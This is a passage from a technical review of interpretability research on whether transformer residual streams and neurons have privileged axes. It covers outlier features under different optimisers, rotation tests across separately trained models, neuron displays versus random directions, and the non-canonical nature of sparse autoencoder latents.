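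Separate gains can therefore affect training, even though the next matrix can absorb them afterwards. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers persist under Adam even with a single gain. Together, the results suggest that either an axis-dependent optimiser or separate gains can be enough to produce outliers.

### Learned rotations and Muon

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam in rotated axes derived from the gradients rather than chosen at random. They measured each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, then calculated a version of kurtosis on those sizes. This version equals 1 when all the sizes are equal, so the values are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

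In a standard 125-million-parameter transformer, switching from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to SOAP reduced this measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. In a model with additional gates in its attention layers, the same switch reduced the measure less, from 28.8 to 16.7, while making AdamW less adaptive by increasing a constant in its denominator reduced it to 16.0. Rotating the optimiser's axes, as SOAP does, therefore does not always reduce the measure more than weakening the optimiser's coordinatewise adjustment.

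Muon, a newer optimiser, is rotationally equivariant for weight matrices. We can write any gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations and Σ stretches along the axes. Muon removes Σ and uses an approximation of UVᵀ as its step. If we rotate the gradient to RG, its decomposition becomes (RU)ΣVᵀ and the step becomes RUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated by R.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 361 with Muon for every parameter, and 0.04 with their full method, which uses Muon for most weights and Adam for the token embeddings. The full method also uses a single gain in each normalisation layer and adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers that Adam creates there.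 Versions without one or both of these two changes had an excess kurtosis between 67 and 1,575.

Muon alone removed most of the excess but left a large amount. A step that is equivariant for each matrix doesn't make the whole training process equivariant if other parameters are still tied to individual coordinates. Park and colleagues then used the full method to train a model on a trillion tokens and again found no outliers, so the result is not limited to small models or short training runs.

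Evidence from fine-tuning is weaker. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon produced lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and practically the same on two others. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has outliers or lacks them, so it is a poor test of how they first arise.

### What the large values do

An optimiser's axes can explain why a large component lies on a coordinate without explaining why the network has a large component at all. One possible reason is that, under normalisation, a large entry shrinks the others. For example, dividing the state (3, 4, 0) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the third entry is 12 instead, the length is 13 and the normalised state is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two entries are now much smaller, and the next layer can give the third a small weight so that it contributes little itself.

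Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers rescale the other coordinates. They found fixed coordinates with large values on most tokens in several open language models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In models where outliers had this role, the gains on the outlier coordinates could be as small as 0.006, compared with an average near 1. The outliers could therefore change the scale of the other coordinates without dominating the next layer's input.

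This would work equally well with a large component in any direction, because a state's length doesn't depend on the axes. But a model with separate gains can suppress a large component by changing one gain if the component lies along a coordinate axis. Otherwise, the next matrix has to suppress it. This may partly explain why separate gains brought the outliers back under OrthoAdam.

Qiu and colleagues tested their explanation in models with two billion parameters. Training failed when they capped residual-stream values at 100 or lower. A cap of 1,000 allowed training but raised the loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. In a model with gated attention, they then added a learned gate after normalisation, giving the network another way to adjust its scale. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. The network apparently benefits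 from being able to rescale its state, which it can do by means other than outliers.

They also replaced normalisation with a function that applies tanh to each coordinate separately, which gives the stream's axes architectural privilege. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, although the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. If architectural privilege were the main cause of outliers, we would expect outliers to increase. The comparison isn't clean, because the new model trained only at a much lower learning rate, and He and colleagues found that lower rates reduce outliers by themselves. Even so, a coordinatewise operation on the stream does not have to produce very large coordinates.

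He et al. reached a similar conclusion while still using an ordinary adaptive optimiser. They removed the standard normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, including one that prevents attention from concentrating on a single token. At seven billion parameters, their measure of kurtosis averaged more than 600 in the standard model but never exceeded 10 in the modified one, with almost the same loss. Adam's coordinatewise updates therefore do not by themselves produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He et al. attribute the outliers to the combination of normalisation and an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately.

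Some of the largest values, called massive activations, occur at only one token position. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and nearly constant across inputs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether they arise because the residual stream serves too many functions. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for their answer, but a massive activation formed inside that channel too, again in a fixed coordinate at the first token. Adding a penalty to encourage sparsity made the activation larger.

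A large, stable value seems useful to these models wherever they produce their output. Such values are not essential, since the attention heads in Park and colleagues' model still concentrated on particular tokens without them. Outlier coordinates are poor evidence that features lie on the axes, because a value that is large on nearly every input, or always large at the first token, carries little information about the text's content.

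### Directions that depend on the prompts

Outlier coordinates stay much the same across inputs, but most high-variance directions do not. Variance depends on both the network and the set of inputs, so a different set can single out different directions even if the weights stay the same. For example, differences between English and French can't contribute to the variance if every prompt is in English.

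Nelson Guda measured this effect in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, published in August 2026. For each prompt, he took the residual-stream state at the last token and removed the part along the read-out direction of the token the model predicted. He then used PCA to find the directions in which the remaining states varied most across prompts, and calculated how many dimensions this variation effectively occupied.

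His measure is the participation ratio. If the variances along the principal axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Two directions with equal variance give a participation ratio of 2. If the variances are instead 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

Guda used two main sets of prompts. The first contained 224 short questions with one-token answers, in 14 groups of 16. The questions in a group had the same meaning and answer but differed in wording, format and irrelevant introductory text. The second contained 96 story openings for the model to continue. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the leading variation had an average effective dimensionality of 3.97 for the questions and 13.6 for the stories. The dimensionality for the stories ranged from 5.9 to 23.4 across models and did not correlate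 with the width of the stream.

Further tests suggested that the stories gave a higher number because the set contained more distinct items, rather than because they were more complex, as Guda first thought. Adding clutter or changing the format of the questions hardly affected the result, but using more distinct questions with the same total number of prompts increased it substantially. Both sets used about five or six dimensions to separate their broad groups. Almost all the difference came from variation within the groups, which was much greater for the stories.

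He therefore warns that the measure describes a population of prompts and cannot show how many dimensions a model uses to process a single prompt. The values for questions (3.97) and stories (13.6) are not counts of the features that an individual question or story activates.

Guda also found that the direction of the predicted token was about 84–87 degrees from the main axes of variation. He interprets this as evidence that models keep most of their variation away from the read-out. These angles, like Oskin's, are close to what we would expect by chance. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction is typically about 88 degrees from a given four-dimensional subspace and about 87 degrees from a twelve-dimensional one.

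Guda's interventions provide better evidence that the high-variance directions matter. About 70% of the way through each model, he applied a fixed random rotation within the leading subspace for the story prompts at every generation step. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. When he did the same in a random 12-dimensional subspace, the text first diverged after about 23 tokens on average. However, a random subspace usually contains much less of the state, so rotating within it moves the state less, and Guda acknowledges that this control is not entirely clean.

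He also found that states form tighter local clusters in the directions selected after removing the prediction than in ordinary principal components. He also acknowledges that this comparison can't show that the predicted token is responsible, because principal components don't start from any chosen token, and starting from some other token might produce the same pattern. He doesn't know why the effective dimensionality doesn't grow with the width of the stream, and he has not tested models wider than 8,192 coordinates.

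Guda proposes that, at a minimum, a privileged geometry should be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream. He argues that his ordering of directions exceeds this minimum because a direction's position also predicts how soon an intervention changes the output. But the ordering starts from the variance between prompts, so it depends on the choice of prompts. Two analysts studying the same model, one with the short questions and the other with the stories, could correctly identify different leading directions.

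## Whether separately trained networks share the same axes

If two separately trained networks respond in the same way along their stored axes, something in the networks or their training must be responsible, because an analyst's habits affect only which axes she looks at. Researchers test whether the axes are shared by pairing the units of the two networks, then rotating one network's axes to see whether the pairs match less well.

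### Matching units and rotating the axes

To compare two networks, we run both on the same inputs and record each unit's response profile, which is its activations across all the inputs. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one network need not correspond to unit 5 in the other. We therefore match each unit in the second network to the unit in the first whose profile correlates most strongly with its own. We then measure each pair's correlation on new inputs and average the results.

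Suppose two networks each have two units and represent the same two signals, s₁ and s₂, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first network has s₁ on its first unit and s₂ on its second, while the second network has them the other way round. Each unit correlates perfectly with a unit in the other network, so the score is 1. If we rotate the first network's axes by 45 degrees, its units carry 0.71s₁ − 0.71s₂ and 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂. Each now has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any unit in the second network, so the score falls to 0.71. A rotation of 22.5 degrees would lower it only to 0.92.

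CKA, which ignores rotations, would give these networks a perfect score throughout.

A rotation in a larger space can also be applied gradually. It consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, so multiplying every angle by 0.3 carries out 30% of it. If the native axes have no special relation to the other network, the score should stay about the same as the rotation goes from 0% to 100%. Even random axes will rarely score zero, because units often share some common signal. The evidence for recurrence is therefore the difference between the native and rotated scores, not a high native score alone.

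The similarity score also depends on the matching rule. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out a problem with letting several units share one partner. Suppose a network has six units, three identical to those of network X and three identical to those of an unrelated network Y. X and Y each match the six-unit network perfectly, although they don't match each other at all. Soft matching gives every unit a fixed share of the total weight, which it can divide among several partners, so the six-unit network scores only 50% against each of X and Y.

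### Earlier results from image networks

Khosla and Williams applied soft matching to convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs. They compared networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images. In each comparison, in both early and late layers, the match became steadily worse as they rotated one network's axes. They concluded that the networks' axes align more closely than chance would predict, and suggested that nonlinearities such as ReLU might be the reason.

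Brown and colleagues were more sceptical. Like Godfrey and colleagues, they found that retraining the later layers could not make up for a rotation just before a nonlinearity. Rotating several successive layers did about as much damage as replacing them with random weights.

Brown and colleagues then looked for the best one-to-one pairing of units between networks with different starting weights. The average correlation between paired units was well below 1 and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the smallest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. They therefore concluded that only some bases work well, but that training does not lead to a unique one.

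These results are compatible because Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated axes, while Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. Untrained networks might respond mostly to a few simple properties, such as brightness, which would make their units correlate whichever axes we used. Without a rotation control, we can't tell how much of the untrained networks' higher score depends on their axes.

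Brown and colleagues also trained one network, copied its first two blocks into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. The later units of the two networks matched much better than those of networks trained entirely separately. A layer's axes therefore depend partly on the outputs of earlier layers.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) later applied the rotation test to vision networks, hearing networks and the brain's sensory areas. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in that study matched better than rotated ones across all of these, and came fairly close to the best match that any rotation could achieve.

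### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. Nine were transformers, and three were versions of Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. They gave the models 627 ordinary sentences and averaged each coordinate's activation over the words in each sentence. To compare models, they paired Pythia-160M, a small open model, with each of the other 11 and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed.

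They also compared the models with brain scans of nine people reading the same sentences in two experiments. The target units here were voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) in the areas that respond to language.

| Compared with | Native axes | Random rotation | Cases where native axes did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 models |
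| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 models |

The brain correlations are low partly because the measurements are noisy. Even in the voxels chosen for reliability, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 on average in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

The two copies of Pythia-160M matched better than any other pair, with a score of 0.30, but rotation reduced their score by about as much as it did for other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall without noticeably increasing the advantage of the native axes.

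All of these comparisons test whether axes recur, but an axis can recur without having a meaning that people would recognise. Two models might each have a coordinate that combines sentiment and punctuation in the same proportions, while a third might have a coordinate for sentiment that no other model shares. De Varda and colleagues therefore tested separately for interpretable content, using properties of words and sentences as targets instead of units in another system. They looked for the single coordinate that best tracked each property, then rotated the axes and repeated the search.

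| Property | Native score minus rotated score | Models where native axes did better | Score after the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

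For the last column, de Varda and colleagues searched each layer of each model for a single rotation that would align the layer's axes with all the properties at once. They fitted the rotation on one set of examples and tested it on another. The rotated axes did far better than the native axes, so they call the native axes "partially canonical".

The size of that improvement is limited evidence for the rotated basis as a whole, because the properties amount to only 23 target variables, while even the smallest of these models has hundreds of coordinates. If a model represents each property along some direction, and these directions are not too close together, a rotation can give each property its own axis. A high score therefore shows that the model represents the properties along directions, but not that the other rotated axes are better than the native ones.

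The brain comparison is a fairer test because a single rotation has to fit many voxels. Across all the voxels in the language areas, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation found. In the second they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation.

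De Varda and colleagues also trained linear readouts, which predict a property from a weighted sum of all the coordinates. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis in the native axes than in rotated ones, so they were more concentrated on a few coordinates. This result does not depend on finding one best coordinate for each property.

### How the difference grows during training

To find out when the native axes gain their advantage, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, using five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and 29 points in training. Before training, the native axes scored an average of 0.003 higher than random ones, which is too little to distinguish from zero. By the end, the average difference was 0.014, and it had grown at every size. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training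 steps.

At every model size except the smallest, the native and rotated match scores rose early in training, then fell and partly recovered, while the difference between them slowly increased. In the two largest sizes, a similarity measure unaffected by rotation rose throughout training. The advantage of the native axes is therefore not a by-product of the models becoming more alike overall.

This pattern fits the distinction between architectural and statistical privilege. If the architecture alone caused the effect, it would have been present at the start of training. Its late growth suggests that training gradually aligns part of what the models learn with their stored coordinates.

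### What a difference of 0.02 shows

The difference between models is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If native and rotated axes were equally good and the pairs were independent, the native axes would do better in all 12 pairs about once in 4,000 times. The pairs are not fully independent, because all 12 include Pythia-160M, but the training results show the same effect in pairs without it.

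The difference is much harder to interpret for individual coordinates, because the score is an average. Suppose 1,000 target units each have a correlation of 0.25 with their best partner in the rotated axes. If the native axes raised every correlation by 0.021, the average would be 0.271. It would also be 0.271 if 30 units rose from 0.25 to 0.95 and the other 970 did not change. No single coordinate would be much use to an analyst in the first case, but in the second, 3% of the coordinates would recur almost exactly and would be worth identifying. The distribution of scores across units would distinguish these cases.

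Outlier coordinates could also account for part of the difference. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, it affects only one unit in the native axes, but a random rotation spreads its variance over every axis, where it can obscure the other signals. The match would then get worse even if the remaining native axes were no better than random ones. De Varda and colleagues standardise the activations so that every unit has the same variance. This would solve the problem only if they did it before rotating, and they do not specify the order. They did encounter extreme values, and had to leave out the first token of each sentence because its very large activations inflated the results.

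Superposition can make two networks look less alike than they are if they represent the same features in different combinations, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and are combined with equal weights. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its partner in the other combines that feature with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one unit combines features 1 and 2 and its partner combines features 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5.

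They confirmed this in toy models that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two copies trained from different starting weights combined their shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one copy had a close match in the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each copy to separate the features. With 16 or 32 neurons, the autoencoders' units matched much better than the neurons had. With 8 neurons they matched less well, possibly because the two copies had kept different features.

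A low matching score therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned different features, because networks can share features without sharing axes. For someone interested in feature directions, shared features may matter more than shared axes.

### When a task forces the axes to match

There is also a theoretical reason to expect neuron axes to recur. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two linearly related networks must have the same axes.

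Their theorem concerns layers with a coordinatewise nonlinearity. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the first network's inputs to the nonlinearity into the second's for every example in the task. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in the first is a rescaled copy of a unit in the second. A rotation normally gives weak alignment without strong alignment. But networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers must be strongly aligned at the earlier layer if the task uses every unit in it.

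We can see why by rotating a ReLU layer with two neurons. Suppose network A's neurons receive z₁ and z₂, and the next layer's inputs are ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). Network B's neurons receive z₁ and z₂ rotated by 45 degrees, so the networks are weakly aligned at this layer. A's next-layer inputs have creases along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, where its neurons switch on. B's neurons switch on along the lines z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂, and a linear map of their outputs can have creases only along those lines. No linear map can therefore turn B's next-layer inputs into A's, so the networks are not weakly aligned at the next layer.

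For the next layers to be weakly aligned, every crease in one network must coincide with a crease in the other. The inputs to corresponding neurons are then linear functions that are zero in the same places, so they are multiples of each other. The multiple can be negative, because a ReLU neuron's crease is in the same place whichever side the neuron is active on. Softplus has no creases, but Yamins and Nayebi make a similar argument from its curvature, which implies that matching units are equal without rescaling.

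The theorem depends on several assumptions. A ReLU neuron counts as used only if its input falls on both sides of zero during the task and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. This excludes neurons whose input stays above zero throughout the task.

Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty for a given layer as the fewest neurons in that layer that a network of that design could use and still perform the task well enough. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 600, at least 60% of the axes must match. They suspect the proportion is moderate or high in real networks, because larger models keep improving, but they have not measured it.

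The biggest assumption is that the two networks are exactly linearly related, which real networks almost never are. Yamins and Nayebi therefore prove an approximate version, in which the guaranteed proportion of matching axes falls as the errors in the linear relation grow. The formula for this proportion contains constants that they have not calculated for any real architecture, so we don't know how small the errors must be for the guarantee to be useful.

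A further theorem gives a reason to expect networks to be linearly related. If two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at their final layer, then their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. However, training does not choose weights evenly from that space, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it could favour the exceptions.

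The poor matches that Brown and colleagues found are consistent with these theorems. They show that the theorems' ideal conditions did not hold in those image networks, either because the networks were not closely enough related or because they had many spare neurons.

### Why the theorem leaves out the residual stream

Since no nonlinearity acts on the residual stream's individual coordinates, we can rotate the stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any MLP neuron's activations. Two transformers could therefore have matching MLP neurons but unrelated residual stream axes.

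Yamins and Nayebi find that their result applies to MLP neurons and, in a modified form, to attention heads. For the residual stream, they establish only a linear relation. They use this to explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), who studied the residual stream, found no sign of privileged axes in vision transformers.

De Varda and colleagues did find a preference for the stream's native axes in language models, so something the theorem doesn't cover must cause it. They suggest that the preference comes from Adam's effect on the weights through which MLP neurons write to the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, its response profile will resemble theirs. If those neurons recur in other models, the coordinate may recur too. A feature could be on a differently numbered coordinate in each model and still match, because the matching test ignores the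 numbering.

They have not tested this explanation. They could do so by repeating the comparison with models trained by methods that remove outlier coordinates, such as OrthoAdam. If Adam's bias toward the stored axes causes the difference between native and rotated axes, that difference should shrink or disappear.

### Models that agree up to a rotation

McCann (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, arguing that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. He compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds, along with small transformers trained to check sequences of brackets.

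McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia and used it to reconstruct activations from another. At most layers, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. He then fitted a single rotation to line up the two copies' activations on a batch of text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance.

This is good evidence that the copies' activations have similar geometry. It doesn't show that their axes are unrelated, because the autoencoder depends on each signal being on a particular numbered coordinate, so it would also fail if two models had identical axes in a different order. To separate these possibilities, McCann could have fitted a reordering of the coordinates and compared the result with the full rotation's.

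McCann's main tests of randomness have the same problem. He measured the distance between each fitted rotation and the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate in place, by taking the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. In a stream with 512 coordinates, a random rotation should give √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and his fitted rotations averaged 31.99. But a random reordering of the coordinates gives about 31.97, since on average only one coordinate stays where it was. He also found that the rotations' eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which they turn, were distributed like those of random rotations. But the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are also spread almost evenly around a circle, so this test is unlikely to distinguish a reordering from a random rotation.

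The distance from each fitted rotation to the nearest reordering averaged 29.6. Perfectly matching axes would give zero, so the axes do not match one for one. McCann attributes the small drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to chance, because the best of so many reorderings will always be somewhat closer.

Chance may not account for all of it. In a random 512-dimensional rotation, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.134. Even if a reordering could select the largest entry in every row, the distance would be √(1024 − 2 × 512 × 0.134), or about 29.8. The observed distance of 29.6 is slightly smaller and varied by only about 0.03 between cases. The difference could reflect the preference that de Varda and colleagues found. But this calculation assumes that McCann considered only reorderings without sign changes, and allowing sign changes would bring the chance value close to 29.6.

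A rotation also does not seem to fully account for how the copies are related. After the rotation, the autoencoder's features had an average correlation of only 0.25–0.44 between copies, depending on the layer. As with CKA, a method can reproduce most of the variance and still miss smaller differences that matter.

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each copy, and nearly all their feature directions matched closely at the middle layers without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the copies' activations, which should make the directions needed to reconstruct those activations differ too. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance.

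McCann's findings conflict with those of de Varda and colleagues only if we take "random" literally. If the two streams were related by a perfectly random rotation, rotating one of them again would produce another random rotation, so native and rotated axes would score the same on average. De Varda and colleagues found that native axes scored higher by the end of training at all five sizes of Pythia, including the 70-million-parameter size that McCann studied. The relation therefore can't be perfectly random, unless something like the outlier problem explains their result.

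But the relation could still be too close to random for McCann's tests to detect the difference. If so, both sets of results are consistent with separately trained language models having much in common, with a small part of it following the stored axes and most of it lying in other directions. This also agrees with Oskin's finding that models with different middle-layer axes perform equally well.

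## Bases supplied by the analyst's tools

The stored axes of the residual stream recur across language models only slightly more than random axes do. Yet analysts often study activations one stored coordinate at a time, so they describe what they find in the native basis whether or not anything in the network makes that basis special. Other tools introduce their own axes, and some cannot detect special axes at all.

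### What a neuron display does

To make a neuron display, a program runs the network on many inputs and stores the activations in an array, with one row per input and one column per unit. The analyst picks a column, and the program shows the ten or so inputs with the highest values in it. The analyst then looks for something these inputs have in common and names the unit after it.

If φ(x) is the activation vector for input x, the display shows the inputs with the largest inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. We could just as easily rank the inputs by ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for another direction v. The usual display uses eᵢ because the values ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ are already in a column.

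A coherent display is therefore evidence for the native axes only if other directions give less coherent displays. Other directions might do just as well, because networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, sentences about music lie near (10, 0), sentences about maths near (0, 10) and sentences about sport near (−7, −7), with every sentence less than 1 away from its group's point.

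| Direction | Music | Maths | Sport | Top ten sentences | Top ten if the collection has no music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a native axis | 10 | 0 | −7 | Music | Maths |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 6 | −9.8 | Music | Maths |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −6 | −8 | 9.8 | Sport | Sport |

Each direction looks like a detector for one topic, although only one of them is a native axis. The last column shows that the name an analyst gives a direction can also depend on the collection of sentences. Without the music sentences, an analyst would call the first unit a maths unit, even though its value for maths sentences is close to zero. Maths sentences would rank first only because the sport sentences score even lower.

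### Early comparisons with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in two image classifiers, a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For each unit and each direction, they looked at the images from outside the training set that produced the highest activations. The images for random directions seemed just as coherent as those for single units. One set, for example, contained digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the native basis was no better than a random one for inspecting what a layer represents.

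They judged the rows by eye and reported no counts, so their result shows only that this kind of inspection did not separate units from random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet using Bau and colleagues' rotation test, which relies on labelled image regions. The two studies may have looked at different layers, but their results probably differ mainly because the rotation test is a stricter measure.

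Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a more careful version with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took the final hidden state of BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than current ones, for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked whether they shared a pattern. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

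| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they reported. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for single coordinates. The patterns also differed between collections of sentences. On Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections they described dated historical events, and in the novels they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, a coordinate had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

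Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation resembles the example with music and maths. A linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy, so each occupied its own region of the space. Within a region, similar sentences lay close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tended to resemble each other. A few unusual sentences also recurred. One Quora question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. But removing the most unusual sentences did not remove the illusion.

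The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the final hidden state, and no nonlinearity acts on these coordinates individually. We should therefore not expect them to differ much from random directions, and the result does not carry over to MLP neurons.

It also doesn't show that BERT's directions have no stable meaning. For each coordinate, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands, from lowest to highest value, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each band. For 1.9% of coordinate-token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily through the bands in all four collections. If the bands were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. So some directions are consistently related to the text, but a list of ten extreme sentences is a poor way to find the relation.

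### The axes of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to avoid these problems because it learns its directions from the activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x̂ is its reconstruction of x. Each entry of f is called a latent. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec, and the SAE adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. Training typically minimises

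‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) is larger when more latents are active and λ sets how much that matters.

This objective does not depend on the network's stored axes. If we rotate every activation by R, we can replace W_enc with W_enc R⁻¹, W_dec with R W_dec and b_dec with R b_dec. The latents stay the same, and the reconstruction errors keep the same size because a rotation preserves lengths.

The SAE has its own axes, one for each latent. Its nonlinearity σ usually acts on each latent separately, so the latents are architecturally privileged for the same reason as the neurons of a ReLU layer. Some SAEs instead use TopK, which also singles out these axes because it keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. In either case, the privilege comes from the SAE's architecture rather than from the network under study, so an SAE with random weights would have it too.

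The analyst chooses the nonlinearity, the number of latents, and either λ or k, and these choices affect which directions the SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents might learn one for each colour and each shape, while a larger SAE with nine might learn one for each combination, such as "blue square".

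Training might favour the nine combined latents because they can reduce the penalty S(f). Suppose S(f) is the sum of the latents' values, and "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Separate latents give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent, with a direction of length 1 halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41. The combined latents therefore have the lower loss, although they contain no information that the separate ones lack.

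### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there.

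"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled latents in the smaller ones, while others captured information that the smaller ones missed, which means the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

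To test whether SAE latents can be divided, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE described each of the first's 49,152 latents as a combination of about four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given a description of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

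This is good evidence that the larger dictionary is not the only reasonable one. It is weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts, because the second SAE has its own size and sparsity setting and explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

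### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even with every setting fixed, the latents an SAE learns can depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is very close for two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions but still far from identical.

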